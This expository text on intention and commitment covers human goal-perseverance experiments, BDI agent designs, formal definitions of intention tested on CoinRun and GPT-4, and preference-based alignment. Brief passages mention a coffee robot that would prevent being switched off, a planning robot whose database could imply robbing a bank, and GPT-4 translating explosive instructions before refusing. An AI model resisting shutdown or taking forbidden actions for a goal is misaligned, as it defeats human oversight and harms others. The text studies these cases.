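Wang and Chang disagree more seriously about choices that can't wait. Wang points out that a car which handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous. Chang accepts that her design would be too slow for some uses, and concludes that the more hard choices an area contains, the less suitable it is for AI. In hiring or foster care the delay is acceptable, because a committee can meet next week. For driving, people could commit themselves in advance to a way of dividing risk between passengers and pedestrians, and build the car to follow it. The car would then have no hard choices to make,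 but the people who set its weights would have treated setting them as a hard choice, not only as tuning.

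## The two-destination experiments: do people commit or maximise?

In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave people a choice between two options that hardly differed, unlike the very different ones facing Sartre's student. Each player steered a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 computer grid to either of two restaurants, which were usually equally far away. The set-up resembles the old philosophical puzzle of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay. Bratman's traveller faced a similar tie between the cab and the bus, and settled it by forming an intention. The researchers looked for signs of such intentions in how people moved.

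The researchers promised players a small bonus for reaching a restaurant quickly and in as few steps as possible. They never mentioned intentions or commitment. For comparison, they ran a Markov decision process (MDP) agent through the same games. *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, a related workshop paper by Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, gives this agent 30 points for reaching either restaurant, deducts a thirtieth of a point per step and discounts future rewards by 10 per cent per step. A restaurant two steps farther away is therefore worth about a fifth less.

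### Keeping to a destination

In the first experiment, 50 students at Zhejiang University played ten rounds. They knew that each move had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong and leaving the figure on a neighbouring square. In the last round, the drift was planned. When a player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the figure one square the opposite way, so the restaurant she had just chosen was now two steps farther away than the other.

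Thirty-five of the 50 students (70 per cent) still went to the restaurant they had first headed for. The MDP agent never did so in 50 simulated runs. When random drifts in the earlier rounds left the two restaurants equally far away, people kept to the original one in 30 of 41 cases, compared with 26 of 52 for the MDP agent. Cheng and colleagues call this goal perseverance. *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, a paper by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues that *Cognition* accepted in 2025, reports a repeat of the experiment with 50 other people, 56 per cent of whom persevered.

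### A path to only one restaurant

The next experiment added walls. Twenty students each played 289 rounds, most of them on maps with a crossroads. One path led to only one restaurant, and an equally short path left both within reach. The MDP agent had no preference between the paths. People's preference depended on how far they had walked before choosing.

| Steps before the crossroads | Chose the path to one restaurant |
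|---|---|
| 0 | 43% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 6 | 80% |

Cheng and colleagues call this self-binding and compare it to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them. It also resembles Ann locking up her second beer, except that neither restaurant was a temptation.

The first two figures in the table could be due to chance, so the researchers tested the effect again with 61 people online. Of those who had walked four steps, 64 per cent took the path to one restaurant, compared with only 34 per cent of those who met the crossroads immediately. People with no time to decide therefore preferred to keep both restaurants available. About half of the 61 played on maps with the same walls but with the restaurants moved slightly, so that both paths left both restaurants within reach. They had no clear preference between the paths,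 which suggests that the layout of the walls wasn't responsible.

### Planning the next move early

In the last of the 2023 experiments, 20 students played a game like Pac-Man. There were always two dots on the screen, and whenever a player ate one, a new one appeared. When the old dot and the new dot were equally far away, players chose the old one about 57 per cent of the time. They also set off towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds on average, compared with 405 for the new one. Cheng and colleagues infer that players planned to eat the old dot next while they were still on their way to the previous one.

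This evidence is weaker because the old dot had also been on the screen for longer. Players need a moment to find a new dot, and that alone could make them slower to set off for it and less likely to choose it.

### Adding a cost for switching

The MDP agent's state consists only of the square it is on. Suppose one player is heading left and another right, and a drift leaves them on the same square, equally far from both restaurants. The MDP agent has to treat the two situations alike, whatever rewards the designer attaches to squares and steps. People treated them differently. When a drift in the last round of the walled game put the figure back at an equal distance from both restaurants, 19 of 20 students returned to the one they had been heading for.

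A utility theorist can add the earlier choice to the agent's state and penalise the agent for changing its mind. Any penalty breaks a tie in favour of the original restaurant, and a penalty worth more than two steps also makes the agent persevere in the first experiment. So an MDP agent with this penalty would behave much as most of the students did. But it would need a record of its decision, and Bratman could say that this record is its intention.

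The source of the charge also matters, because a number chosen to fit the results doesn't explain them. One plausible source is the effort of working out a new route, and Cheng and colleagues tested this by adding a pause after every drift. With a pause of two or five seconds, perseverance fell from 70 to 30 per cent, which suggests many people had carried on because they had no time to think again.

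The researchers take the remaining 30 per cent as a sign that commitment also has some other source, but that is only six of the 20 people in each group. Besides giving people time, the pause may have made them forget where they were going, since they were looking at a blank screen.

Players' choices at the crossroads are harder to explain by costs. A switching cost gives a player who will not change restaurants anyway no reason to prefer either path. A deliberation cost is a better explanation, because a player on the open path may keep comparing the two restaurants. But that cost should also have put off players who met the crossroads immediately, and they preferred the open path. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, add that players who reached the crossroads later had had more time to think, so limits on thinking should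 have affected them less.

A utility theorist could reply that keeping both restaurants available is useful until people have studied the map, and becomes a nuisance afterwards. This fits the results, but the theorist would be adding both assumptions after seeing them, and nobody has yet tested whether the two together predict anything new.

### An imagined audience

Cheng and colleagues propose that people act as if someone were watching and trying to tell where they are going. They built an agent that works in this way:

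1. It starts as an ordinary MDP agent with a reward for reaching either destination.
2. After each step, it calculates how likely an onlooker would think it was to be heading for each one.
3. When the two probabilities differ by more than 0.08, it picks a destination at random, weighted by those probabilities, and drops the reward for the other.
4. From then on, it also earns a bonus for entering squares that would make its destination clear to the onlooker.

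The bonus leads the agent away from the open path, where an onlooker couldn't tell which destination it had chosen. The agent also returned to its original destination after 90 per cent of the deliberate drifts. Its choices at the crossroads closely matched people's, but the researchers had adjusted two of its settings to fit five data points, so the match is weak evidence. The model also doesn't explain why people prefer the open path when they meet the crossroads immediately, because the agent is indifferent before it commits.

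The researchers also asked 60 people to watch recorded routes and guess the destination. About halfway along, the watchers gave the true destination an average probability of 73 per cent for human routes and 75 per cent for the new agent's, compared with 66 per cent for the ordinary MDP agent's. Human routes were easier to read than the ordinary agent's, but this could be a side effect of deciding early rather than a deliberate attempt to be readable.

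The new agent still maximises expected reward, but its intention changes which rewards it maximises by removing one and adding another. A defender of utility theory could therefore accept the model, though she would have to add that something other than the original rewards determines what the agent pursues.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*, call the imagined watcher a "social inner eye". If commitment began as something people show to each other, a real audience should strengthen it. In the 2025 paper, each condition had 50 participants:

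| Setting | Kept to the original destination |
|---|---|
| Alone in a room | 56% |
| An assistant reading a book behind them | 86% |
| On the same grid as a program they took for a person | 88% |
| On the same grid as another person | 92% |

The effect of the assistant is less certain than the table suggests. The earlier workshop paper also reported 86 per cent with an observer, but the difference from the first experiment's 70 per cent fell just short of statistical significance. The group's findings about timing also vary. The 2024 study reported that an observer made people commit sooner, whereas Cheng and colleagues later found no difference in how soon people's destinations became clear.

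People who shared a grid took longer to reveal where they were going. They also tended to avoid each other's destination, although the researchers had told them it didn't matter if both chose the same one. Pairs of people ended up at different destinations in 66 per cent of rounds.

Distraction is unlikely to fully explain why people persevere more in company, because the assistant's presence didn't make players less efficient in the first nine rounds. Company seems to strengthen commitment, but this doesn't show that people who play alone imagine an audience, and more than half of them persevered too. A utility theorist can also say that people dislike looking indecisive and will take two extra steps to avoid it.

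### Hungry kittens and lost kittens

Chu and Schulz (2022), in *Because I want to*, found that people persevered in a task with no route to plan. Adults read four stories, each with two characters in trouble, such as a family of hungry kittens and a family of lost ones, and chose which to help. They then learned that the option they had chosen would take more work than the other, for instance 20 mouse clicks instead of five, and were allowed to switch. On average they did the harder task in 2.89 of the four stories. Other adults, who were told how much work each option would take before they chose, picked the harder task in only 1.14.

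Chu and Schulz suggest that a goal is rewarding as soon as people adopt it, because it guides what they do and think about next. On this view, people don't reconsider unless the goal loses its point or becomes very burdensome. In a second experiment, some participants learned that the kittens they had chosen had already been helped. They then did the harder task in an average of 0.85 out of two stories, compared with 1.41 when the kittens still needed help.

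Part of the result has a simpler explanation. Someone who chooses the lost kittens may care slightly more about them, even if people in general are evenly divided. In the group that chose first, the favourite always turned out to be the harder one to help. In the group that saw how hard each task was before choosing, the favourite would have been the harder one only about half the time. If people help their favourite however hard that is in a share *p* of cases, and otherwise choose the easier task, the second group would do the harder task in *p*/2 of cases. It did so in 28.5 per cent, which makes *p* 57 per cent. The first group should therefore have done the harder task 57 per cent of the time without any attachment to a goal it had already chosen, and it actually did so 72 per cent of the time. On these assumptions, only the remaining 15 points need another explanation. The restaurants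 are less open to this problem, since it is hard to see why anyone would care which of two identical squares she reached.

Children aged four to six also tended to keep to their choice when it meant copying a harder drawing, although they preferred the easier drawing when they knew beforehand how hard each would be to copy. Cheng and colleagues describe another study, in which six-year-olds committed to a future goal and five-year-olds didn't. Keeping to a choice between two kittens may demand less of a child than following a plan through many steps.

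### Sunk costs

People who show sunk-cost bias, like the filmgoer with his ticket, continue with something because of the money or effort they have already put into it. This bias can't explain the kitten result, because participants had done no work for either family when they decided whether to switch. It also doesn't easily explain the last round of the first restaurant game. Until the drift, each step had brought the figure no closer to one restaurant than to the other, so the player had put equal effort into reaching both.

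One result does look like sunk-cost bias. The odds that a player would persevere rose by 22 per cent with each step she had taken before revealing her destination. Cheng and colleagues think that longer deliberation produces firmer commitment. But a player might have privately chosen a restaurant at the start and counted every step as progress towards it. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Sunk costs don't explain the preference for the old dot, however, since players had made no effort to reach it.

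### Whether the players were irrational

Cheng and colleagues ask whether commitment is a "bug" or a "feature" of the mind. It added two steps to players' routes in the last round, but the researchers had arranged that round so that persevering would be a mistake. In the first nine rounds of that experiment, only 14 of about 450 random drifts made the original restaurant the worse choice. If each mistake added two steps, a player who always ignored drifts would take an extra 14 × 2 ÷ 450, or about 0.06, steps per drift. Checking the distances after every drift would surely take more effort than a sixteenth of a key press. By Bratman's two-level test, the habit of ignoring drifts is good, and the players who followed it in the last round acted reasonably. A utility theorist who counts the effort of thinking can also recommend the habit.

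In their review *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, the psychology and neuroscience researchers Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2026) argue more generally that apparently irrational persistence may be useful because it can save mental effort, protect decisions from interference and keep people motivated when rewards are far off. But Smart's objection to rule-worship still applies to any players who saw that the other restaurant was now closer, and the experiments don't show how many did. The choices of players who didn't notice have no bearing on whether resolute choice is rational.

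If people cared only about taking few steps, a defender of the normative claim can call persevering a mistake, however many people do it. The experiments are stronger evidence against the descriptive claim, at least when it models people with an MDP that keeps no record of past decisions. Even so, people usually switched when the difference was large, giving up the old dot 83 per cent of the time when it was five steps farther away than the new one.

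## Software agents built with intentions

If an MDP agent kept a record of the restaurant it had chosen, it would behave much like the students who returned to theirs after a drift. Computer scientists have been designing agents with such records since the 1980s, and Bratman worked on one of the early designs. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) addresses the problem that a robot has to find and compare its options in a world that may change before it has finished. Most planning programs of the day worked out a series of actions to reach a goal and then carried it out, on the assumption that nothing would change in the meantime. Decision theory assumed that someone had already listed the options and that comparing them took no time.

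### A filter for options

The design stores the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately, so the agent is called a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. These words refer to data in a program and don't imply that the program has a mind. A library holds recipes, such as how to replace a screen, which are available to the agent but which it may not have decided to use.

Suppose the agent has decided to read a certain book today and to attend a meeting at one o'clock.

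1. A means-end reasoner looks for ways to fill in these partial plans. It might propose borrowing the book from a library or buying it. It can run at any time, but it has to run before it is too late to carry out the plan.
2. An opportunity analyser proposes options that no current plan calls for, in response to changes in the surroundings.
3. A compatibility filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, such as a trip to a distant library that would overlap with the meeting.
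4. A deliberation process weighs the options that remain, using the agent's beliefs and desires, and turns the best one into a new intention.
5. Meanwhile, an override checks every option against a list of important conditions. If an option fails the filter but meets one of these conditions, the agent weighs it against the plan it conflicts with.

The first step implements Bratman's norm of means-end coherence, and the third implements his norm of consistency. The fourth can be an ordinary expected-utility calculation, but it covers only the few options left after the earlier steps.

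It helps to leave plans partial. If the agent plans to spend all its cash at lunch, it can't also plan to buy the book with cash, but it can still plan to buy the book, because it may later decide to pay by card.

The filter saves time only if it is much quicker than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest it could check just for overlaps in time and place. They would also accept an imperfect filter that sometimes lets through an option that conflicts with a plan or blocks one that doesn't.

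### Bold and cautious repairs

The hardest part to design is the override, which determines whether a conflicting option makes the agent reconsider its plan. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it doesn't. They imagine a robot, Rosie, that sets off to repair a computer display and brings a new picture tube.

| What Rosie finds | What it does | Does this pay? |
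|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper |
| The old tube can be repaired | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the small gain isn't worth the time spent thinking |
| The old tube can be repaired but will soon fail again | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No |
| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | Carries on | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Carries on | No |
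| A slightly better spare, slow to compare | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case Rosie fits the worse tube, although it would have chosen the better one if it had compared them. Bratman and colleagues say a well-designed agent should not be criticised for this. The traveller who ignored the $15 saving on the van was in the same position.

No override can ensure that the robot's boldness or caution is always worthwhile. If the agent could tell exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, it could make the change without deliberating. A designer has to accept some mistakes of one kind to avoid more of the other. When tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there is a chance of saving one, even though it will sometimes waste time on a worn-out tube.

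This is Bratman's two-level test applied to a machine. He limited the test for people, so that a good habit doesn't excuse someone who ignores an obviously better option. In 1992 he conjectured that an unrestricted version might suit the design of AI planners. That seems reasonable for Rosie, which can't examine its own rules and so can't be accused of rule-worship. But the 1988 paper also suggests that an agent might eventually adjust its own override when it notices that it too often deliberates fruitlessly or misses opportunities. Such an agent has started to reflect on its habits, so it is less clear that the unrestricted test suits it.

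### Intention as a persistent goal

The 1988 design didn't specify exactly when an agent should drop an intention. In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, answered this with a formal definition. An agent has a *persistent goal* if:

- it has the goal that something will become true, and believes that it isn't true yet; and
- it will not drop the goal until it believes either that the thing has come true or that it never will.

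An agent intends to do an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action and of having believed, just beforehand, that it was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents, so a robot that intends to open a door hasn't carried out its intention if it stumbles and knocks the door open.

The definition mentions only beliefs, goals and time, so it appears to reduce intentions to other states. But it also restricts how goals may change, which utility theory does not. Someone who slightly prefers the cab to the bus can slightly prefer the bus a minute later, for no reason, without breaking any of the four axioms. Bratman could say that the second condition is his stability requirement in another form.

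Cohen and Levesque's basic rule for commitment is also stricter than Bratman's requirement. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, a 1991 paper by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, describes an agent that follows the rule as fanatically committed. A traveller committed in this way to taking a cab to the airport would still take it after a friend offered him a free lift. Cohen and Levesque therefore also allow a relativised commitment, which depends on some further condition, such as there being no cheaper way to the airport.

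A persistent goal also leaves open when the agent will act. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a household robot called Bobby. The first version drops each errand as soon as someone gives it another. The manufacturer makes it more committed, but Bobby now puts off shopping until the last moment, meets a raised bridge on the way and finds the shop closed. Bobby kept its goal until it believed it could no longer achieve it, so its behaviour fits the definition of a persistent goal. Bobby resembles Tenenbaum's procrastinating novelist, but has a deadline.

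van Zee and colleagues therefore attach a time to each intended action and keep beliefs and intentions in one consistent database. Later plans can then assume that earlier ones will succeed, so Bobby can plan to cook at six because it plans to shop at two. It may adopt a plan as long as it doesn't believe that the plan's preconditions will fail. This can have strange results. Suppose Bobby plans to buy food and cleaning equipment but can't afford both. If it could get the money only by robbing a bank in between, the database may imply that it will rob the bank. Bratman's means-end coherence is more demanding, since it requires an agent to settle on means it intends to use.

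### The basic loop

Rao and Georgeff turned these ideas into working systems at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff 1995) gives a practical argument for storing intentions. An agent needs a store of beliefs because it can't observe everything at once, and it needs information about its objectives in order to choose. Once it has chosen, it could recalculate after every change, as they think decision theory demands, but this wastes time. It could also run to the end like an ordinary computer program, but then it risks pursuing a plan that can no longer work. An agent that reconsiders after only some changes needs a record of what it chose, and this record is its intention.

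Their agent repeats a cycle:

1. It reads the events waiting in a queue and generates options.
2. It selects some of the options and adds them to its intentions.
3. It carries out an action if it intends to do one now.
4. It adds any new events to the queue.
5. It drops desires and intentions that it has fulfilled or that have become impossible.

In the pure form of this design, the agent would have to believe everything that follows logically from its beliefs, which no computer can work out in general. The practical systems store only simple facts about the present. Each recipe specifies an event that triggers it and the conditions under which the agent can use it.

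Rao and Georgeff let programmers choose how committed an agent is. A blindly committed agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its intentions. A single-minded agent drops an intention that conflicts with a change in its beliefs, and an open-minded agent also drops one that conflicts with a change in its desires.

One of their systems, OASIS, calculated landing sequences for Sydney airport. It gave each arriving aircraft its own software agent and ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once. The agent that chose the landing order was single-minded, meaning that it kept to the order until all the aircraft had landed or it concluded that the next one couldn't arrive at its assigned time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still arrive on time, it didn't recalculate, even if another order would have been slightly better.

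OASIS was running in parallel trials with live radar data in 1995, but Rao and Georgeff give no figures for how well it sequenced aircraft. They do report that in a separate air-combat simulator, replacing rules written in FORTRAN with plans cut the time to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day. This is good evidence that plans are convenient for programmers, but it doesn't show that agents with intentions make better decisions.

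### The Tileworld

In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) tested that question with a simulated robot that pushes tiles into holes on a grid while its surroundings change unpredictably. They could adjust both the robot and its surroundings, and expected the best policy for reconsidering to depend on the surroundings.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version of Tileworld without tiles. The robot scored points by reaching holes before they disappeared. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the robot's speed, and how long the robot took to make a plan. Bold robots finished each plan before reconsidering, whereas cautious ones reconsidered at every opportunity.

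Bold robots did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time replanning when they could have been moving. When the world changed quickly, cautious robots could do better, because they detected sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. Bold robots also had an advantage when planning was slow, because each reconsideration took longer.

Suppose a robot is heading for a hole ten steps away, and the hole has a 10 per cent chance of vanishing at each step. After five steps, the robot can stop to check whether the hole is still there. If it has gone, checking saves the other five steps. The chance that the hole has gone by then is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, so checking saves 0.41 × 5 = 2.05 steps on average. Checking is worthwhile if it takes as long as one step, but not if it takes as long as three.

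| Chance of vanishing at each step | Chance it has gone by halfway | Average saving | Worth checking if it costs 1 step? | If it costs 3 steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.5 steps | No | No |
| 10% | 41% | 2.05 steps | Yes | No |
| 20% | 67% | 3.4 steps | Yes | Yes |

The sum ignores the risk that the hole will vanish while the robot is checking, which makes checking a little less attractive.

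This is an expected-utility calculation, and so is any comparison of the robots' average scores. The Tileworld results therefore support the view that plans are shortcuts for agents with limited time. They also fit the more recent simulations by Huang and colleagues, in which persistent hunters did better for some rewards and worse for others. Faster computers reduce planning time, which favours caution unless the surroundings also change faster.

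### Translating plans into utilities and back

Rao and Georgeff also showed how to get intentions from a decision tree, a diagram of a person's choices and the chance events that affect them. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, first published in 1991, uses the example of Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives. Phil is sure to keep his seat if he wants it, and keeping it is worth 200 to him. If he runs for the Senate instead, winning is worth 300 and losing 100. He could hold an opinion poll before deciding.

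The translation makes a separate tree for each combination of chance outcomes. The poll may favour the move or not, and Phil may win or lose, so there are four trees, which represent his beliefs together with their probabilities. His goals are the same trees without the branches he doesn't take seriously, such as retiring, and with a payoff on each remaining path. His intentions are the trees with only the best paths kept. If he maximises expected value and thinks his chance of winning is *q*, running for the Senate is worth 100 + 200*q*, so he should run when *q* is above a half.

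Here the probabilities and payoffs determine Phil's intentions, except when options tie. But the trees describe a single decision. They don't determine whether he should reopen the question if he hears news next week, so Rao and Georgeff added their commitment strategies to deal with that.

An MDP covers a series of decisions, and BDI agents and MDP agents can be translated into each other under certain conditions. The best policy for an MDP assigns an action to every state. A programmer can write this policy as a BDI agent's recipes, each of the form "in this state, do that". If the agent always knows which state it is in and never departs from the recipes, it will do what the MDP agent does. For all but small problems, though, the list would be too long to write, and partial plans are useful because they avoid such lists.

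A BDI agent can also be translated into an MDP. Its next action depends on its surroundings and on its beliefs, desires, intentions and waiting events. If the designer includes all of these in the MDP's state, the agent's program becomes a policy. A reward of 1 for every action the program would choose, and 0 for every other action, makes this policy the best one. The translation can fail if the state includes only the surroundings, as the state did for the MDP agent in the restaurant game.

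Under this translation, a maximiser can behave like a planner, so Bratman's claim that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires would be false if it meant that no maximiser could do this. But the translation puts the intentions into the state and copies the rewards from the program's own choices. It explains no more than assigning a utility of 1 to whatever an agent actually did.

A better reduction would start with rewards for results, such as landed aircraft or mended displays, subtract a penalty for computing, and derive when an agent should keep to its plan. The calculation about the vanishing hole does this in a very simple case. If it could be done generally, utility theory would justify Bratman's norms for these agents. The agent would still store its intentions, because that is how it avoids working them out again. Bratman could accept most of this account.

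### Finding intentions in learned behaviour

A BDI agent stores its intentions explicitly, so a programmer can look them up. Most systems trained by machine learning don't, so Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by an agent's reasons for choosing one action over another. On their definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

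In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 10 to him and the trouble of starting the fire costs him 1. Burning the garage is then worth 9, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If he would get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10 and he wouldn't burn it, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car would be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 and he would still burn it, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. The same test gives the common-sense result that Terror Bomber intends to kill the children and Strategic Bomber doesn't. If the children were going to die anyway, Terror Bomber would have no reason to fly, but Strategic Bomber would still need to destroy the plant.

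Ward and colleagues base their definition partly on the philosophy of action. They cite Anscombe and aim to capture the intention *with which* someone acts, as distinct from intentional action and intentions for the future. Like Bratman, they hold that an agent also intends the means to its ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, work the machine and prevent anyone from switching it off too soon, because it could skip any of these steps if the result were already guaranteed. AI safety researchers call such steps instrumental goals.

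Sometimes no single outcome is enough to explain an action. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. The formal definition therefore looks for a set of outcomes *Y*. It compares the agent's actual policy π with an alternative π′:

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π]

The left side is the expected utility of what the agent does. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative if it also came with the outcomes in *Y*. No smaller subset of *Y* can also satisfy the inequality, so the charity newsletter that Alice receives doesn't count as intended.

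The two men at the pump show a limit of this approach. Each values the wage at 3, the deaths of the chiefs at 2 and the effort at −1, so pumping is worth 4. Staying at home is worth 3 with the wage guaranteed, 2 with the deaths guaranteed and 5 with both. The smallest set that satisfies the inequality contains both the wage and the deaths, so the definition implies that each man intends both, although only one of them is pumping in order to kill.

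The definition also fails to capture the traveller's decision to take the cab. The bus was already just as good, so no outcome needs to be guaranteed to make it so, and under the definition there was no intention behind his choice of the cab over the bus. The definition doesn't deal with reconsideration either. Ward and colleagues treat an agent as choosing its whole policy in a single decision, which they say captures commitment, but this means the agent never has to decide whether to keep to an earlier plan.

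### Testing a language model

Nobody can read a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test. They guarantee an outcome and, if the agent then acts differently, count this as evidence that it intended the outcome. They prove that this test agrees with the first definition if the agent maximises expected utility however its surroundings change, and switches policies only for a strict gain. They concede that the test can attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems. For instance, a thermostat that turns off the heating when a room is already warm would pass. On Anscombe's account, by contrast, an agent knows what she intends without observing what she does.

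They first apply the test to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later placed the coin in front of one of these agents, the agent ignored it and carried on to the end, so by this test it hadn't intended to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course to collect them.

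Ward and colleagues then tried GPT-4, OpenAI's language model from 2023. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help. They also instructed it to make a user say "banana", and told it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that the user needed to say "monkey" first, hinted at monkeys until the user said the word, then moved on to bananas.

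The last example comes closest to showing a language model following a plan it has stated. But it is one short conversation, and Ward and colleagues report no success rates for any of these tests.

Another of their examples reveals a problem with the method. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the explosive until he named it, or that the new wording led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. The experimenters can guarantee an outcome in a conversation only by telling the model something, which may change its answer for other reasons. The same doubt applies to the ambulance example, because the news about the ambulance also removes the risk that the user will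 take aspirin instead of calling for help.

### Measuring degrees of intention

In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Graz University of Technology), Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes a measure for agents in Markov decision processes (MDPs), meant to help determine responsibility when an autonomous system causes harm. An agent's *agency* over an event is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities of the event that any policy could produce. The *intention quotient* is where the probability under the agent's actual policy falls between these two, on a scale from 0 to 1.

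Suppose a self-driving car could have made the chance of a collision as low as 5 per cent or as high as 85 per cent, and the way it drove made it 65 per cent. Its agency is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.8, and its intention quotient is (0.65 − 0.05) ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. If the car could hardly have affected the chance of a collision, its agency would be close to 0, and a high quotient would be weak evidence that it intended one.

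A high quotient is evidence of intention, but it doesn't distinguish intending a result from foreseeing it. If destroying the plant is certain to kill the children in the school next door, Strategic Bomber's quotient for their deaths is 1, the same as Terror Bomber's. Cano Córdoba also generates variations on the scenario and examines the agent's behaviour in them. This could distinguish the two pilots, because Strategic Bomber would still bomb the plant if the school were a mile away.

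### Assistants that decide when to act

BDI agents have explicit intentions, but a stored intention doesn't determine when to act on it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the activation problem and thinks it will matter for AI assistants that accompany people all day. In his example, an assistant receives three messages at almost the same time: an important system at its user's workplace is failing, relatives are discussing a school event, and the user hasn't moved for hours, according to a health monitor. The assistant should mention the failure immediately, wait for a pause to suggest a walk, and summarise the school messages later. If the relatives were instead writing that one of the user's children was on the way to hospital, their messages should come first.

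Ferreira proposes that the assistant weigh each message against its standing intentions, what the user has authorised it to do and how certain it is about the situation. It can then act, ask, wait or deliberately do nothing. This is much like the 1988 opportunity analyser and override, but it adds the user's authority, which the user can withdraw. Rosie's override concerned only whether thinking again was worth the time, whereas this assistant must also judge whether it should get involved. Ferreira suggests benchmarks for such assistants but reports no empirical results.

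## An AI assistant guided by the norms of its role

To decide whether a message is worth interrupting its user for, Ferreira's assistant needs a standard for what counts as helping her. The usual answer in AI alignment is that it should satisfy her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who disputed the forecast that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, think this is the wrong standard. They propose that an assistant should follow the norms of being a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those norms.

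### Four assumptions about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as "preferentist" any approach to alignment that relies on several of these assumptions:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- To be aligned with one person, an AI system should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
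- To be aligned with many people, it should do the same for their combined preferences.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports the assumption about many people. Suppose an AI system and everyone it serves satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory and agree about the probabilities, and the system prefers one option to another whenever they all do. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem assumes complete preferences, so it doesn't apply if some of the people are like Sartre's student. It also doesn't determine the weights.

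Adding up preferences can also measure the wrong thing. If a company asks people whether they would enjoy a language model that generates copyrighted short stories, most may say yes, but their enjoyment doesn't settle whether the model should produce the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

### A reference letter in three stages

We can know that someone prefers one thing to another without knowing why, so philosophers call preference a thin concept. Honesty, beauty and health are thick concepts, because applying them both describes and evaluates something. People use such concepts when they give what Anscombe called a desirability characterisation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct their preferences from thick concepts in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide.

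Suppose a woman asks her assistant to help with a reference for a former colleague, who was good at her job but often late. The colleague has applied for a job that involves opening a pharmacy every morning. The woman considers three letters. Letter A praises the colleague and leaves out the lateness, letter B includes the same praise but adds a sentence about the lateness, and letter C only confirms the dates of her employment.

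1. Evaluate: she judges the letters by each value separately. B is the most honest, then C, then A, because anyone reading A would assume that the colleague was punctual. A is the kindest, then B, then C.
2. Commensurate: she works out how the two values bear on each other in this case. Patients will be waiting outside the pharmacy, so she treats honesty as a minimum standard, which A fails. She ranks the other two by kindness.
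3. Decide: she sends B.

A month later the colleague applies for a job with flexible hours. Leaving out the lateness would no longer mislead anyone, so A is honest enough as well as kindest, and the woman prefers it to B. She has reversed her preference without changing her values. An assistant that had recorded only her earlier preference for B over A would include a pointless complaint about lateness in the new letter.

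A utility theorist could score each letter for honesty and kindness and let the weights depend on the job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favour of this, but object that weights force a ranking of every pair of options. In their model, the second stage can leave two letters unranked if the woman can't say which matters more. They also doubt that a program can treat honesty as a feature of the text, since judging whether A is honest requires working out what a reader will infer. They think language models may have learned enough about such concepts to help, as part of a more structured model of human thinking. They propose the three stages as a description of how people think, which an assistant might use to understand its user. They report no tests of it.

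They also complain that AI researchers represent goals, desires and intentions alike as rewards. They think Bratman's partial plans may represent intentions better. They say little more about this, but the difference would affect what an assistant does. If the woman has decided to go to Lisbon and asks for a hotel, an assistant that treats her intention as a partial plan will look for hotels in Lisbon. One that represents her only as a set of rewards for different holidays has no reason to treat the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona as settled.

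### What a good assistant does

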